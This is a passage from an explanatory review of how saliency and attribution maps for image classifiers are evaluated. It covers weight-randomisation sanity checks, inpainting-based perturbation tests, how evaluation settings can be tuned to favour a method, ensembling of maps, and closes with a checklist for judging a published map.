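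A map that puts relevance on the background may be describing the classifier correctly. The classifier in the example subtracts x₂, so a map without x₂ would misdescribe it. Clark and colleagues hold that x₂ should score zero, because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the class. They argue that people expect a map to show what is really connected with the answer, for example in a medical diagnosis. A low score on this test can mean either that the map is wrong or that it is right about a classifier that uses the background. The experimenter could tell the two apart by changing the background around a fixed figure and running the classifier again.

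*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same smoothed backgrounds. It also uses brain scans with artificial lesions, which have less regular shapes and more realistic surroundings.

### Randomising the weights

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by randomizing the weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in a single layer while the others stay trained, and comparing the maps before and after. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the test showed that maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, looked convincing but hardly depended on the weights. A related test retrains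 the network on shuffled labels.

The result also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed on these pictures. When a picture shows a single object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, whether or not the classifier has been trained.

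Removal maps could also look partly the same when the classifier changes, because a conditional score depends partly on the fill-in model and the segmentation algorithm sets the outlines of superpixels. It is therefore safer to compare how two maps rank the patches than to judge by eye whether the maps look alike.

### Repainting the evidence

Realistic inpainting makes the test pictures less strange. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* repaints the top-ranked 10 to 50 percent of a picture to look like the classifier's second-choice class, and counts a success only if the classifier switches to that class. When pixels were deleted, blurred or averaged instead, real maps were often hard to tell from random ones, and SmoothGrad came first on convolutional networks. With repainting, Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, came first. The paper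 attributes SmoothGrad's earlier lead to its scattered top pixels, because removing them confuses the classifier whether or not they matter. ROAR has the opposite bias, since removing scattered pixels does the least harm there.

The repainting test is also partly circular, because it weights each success by how well the tested method's own map of the new picture agrees with the repainted area. The paper also reports that its rankings agree better with people's preferences, but this shows that people find the winning maps convincing, not that the classifier used the regions they highlight.

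The generator also has to be chosen. In the study of seal detection, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried four inpainting models and picked Stable Diffusion after looking at the results, because two of the others often left unrealistic or incomplete fillings and the third was inconsistent. Classifiers that detect AI-edited pictures can sometimes be tested without choosing a generator. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes filling the removed region with the corresponding pixels from the unedited original.

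### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for test settings that would favour a chosen method. They tried 18 combinations, varying the number of pixels removed per step, the filling (two kinds of noise or blurring) and whether the maps were rescaled, using only values common in the literature. On handwritten digits, changing only the filling, from uniform noise to blurring, moved layer-wise relevance propagation from last place to first and the sensitivity map from first to second.

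On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, the sensitivity map still ranked first whichever method they tried to favour, although its lead became very small in one case.

Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. On a scale where lower is better, layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the sensitivity map 0.41, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31. Averaging makes manipulation harder, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. It also doesn't separate the top two methods in these results.

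Fixing the settings in advance takes less computation. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains the image classifier VMamba, tunes its method on one set of pictures and tests it on 1,000 others. The test uses both removal orders and fills the removed areas with the average colour, a choice made beforehand. The paper then repeats the test on the same maps, using blurring instead of the average colour.

Averaging maps from several methods can produce a worse map than the best single method. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) combined maps from ten methods for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Masking the 20 patches ranked highest by the best single method reduced the classifier's accuracy to 34 percent. Masking the top 20 from a plain average reduced it only to 37 percent, which indicates a worse map. Combining only the methods whose rankings fitted an assumed pattern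 of random error reduced accuracy to between 30 and 32 percent, but the best single method still scored better on a related measure based on how often the prediction changed. Averaging also won't remove a mistake that several methods share.

### A checklist for a published map

- **The prediction.** Which class does the map explain, does it use the class score or the probability, and how confident was the classifier?
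- **The filling.** Did the test fill gaps with a different model from the one used to make the map?
- **The order.** Are there results for both removal orders, next to a random map and an edge filter?
- **The sharpness.** Does the map still win against a competing map with the same patch size and the same amount of blur?
- **The settings.** Did the researchers fix them before seeing the results, and does the ranking survive a second filling and another patch size?
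- **The weights.** Does the ranking of the patches change when random weights replace the trained ones?
- **The known cases.** Does the method work on synthetic pictures with redundant parts and correlated backgrounds, and does the test count every pixel the classifier uses or only those related to the class?
- **The margin.** Is the lead over the next method larger than the variation between repeated runs and between pictures?
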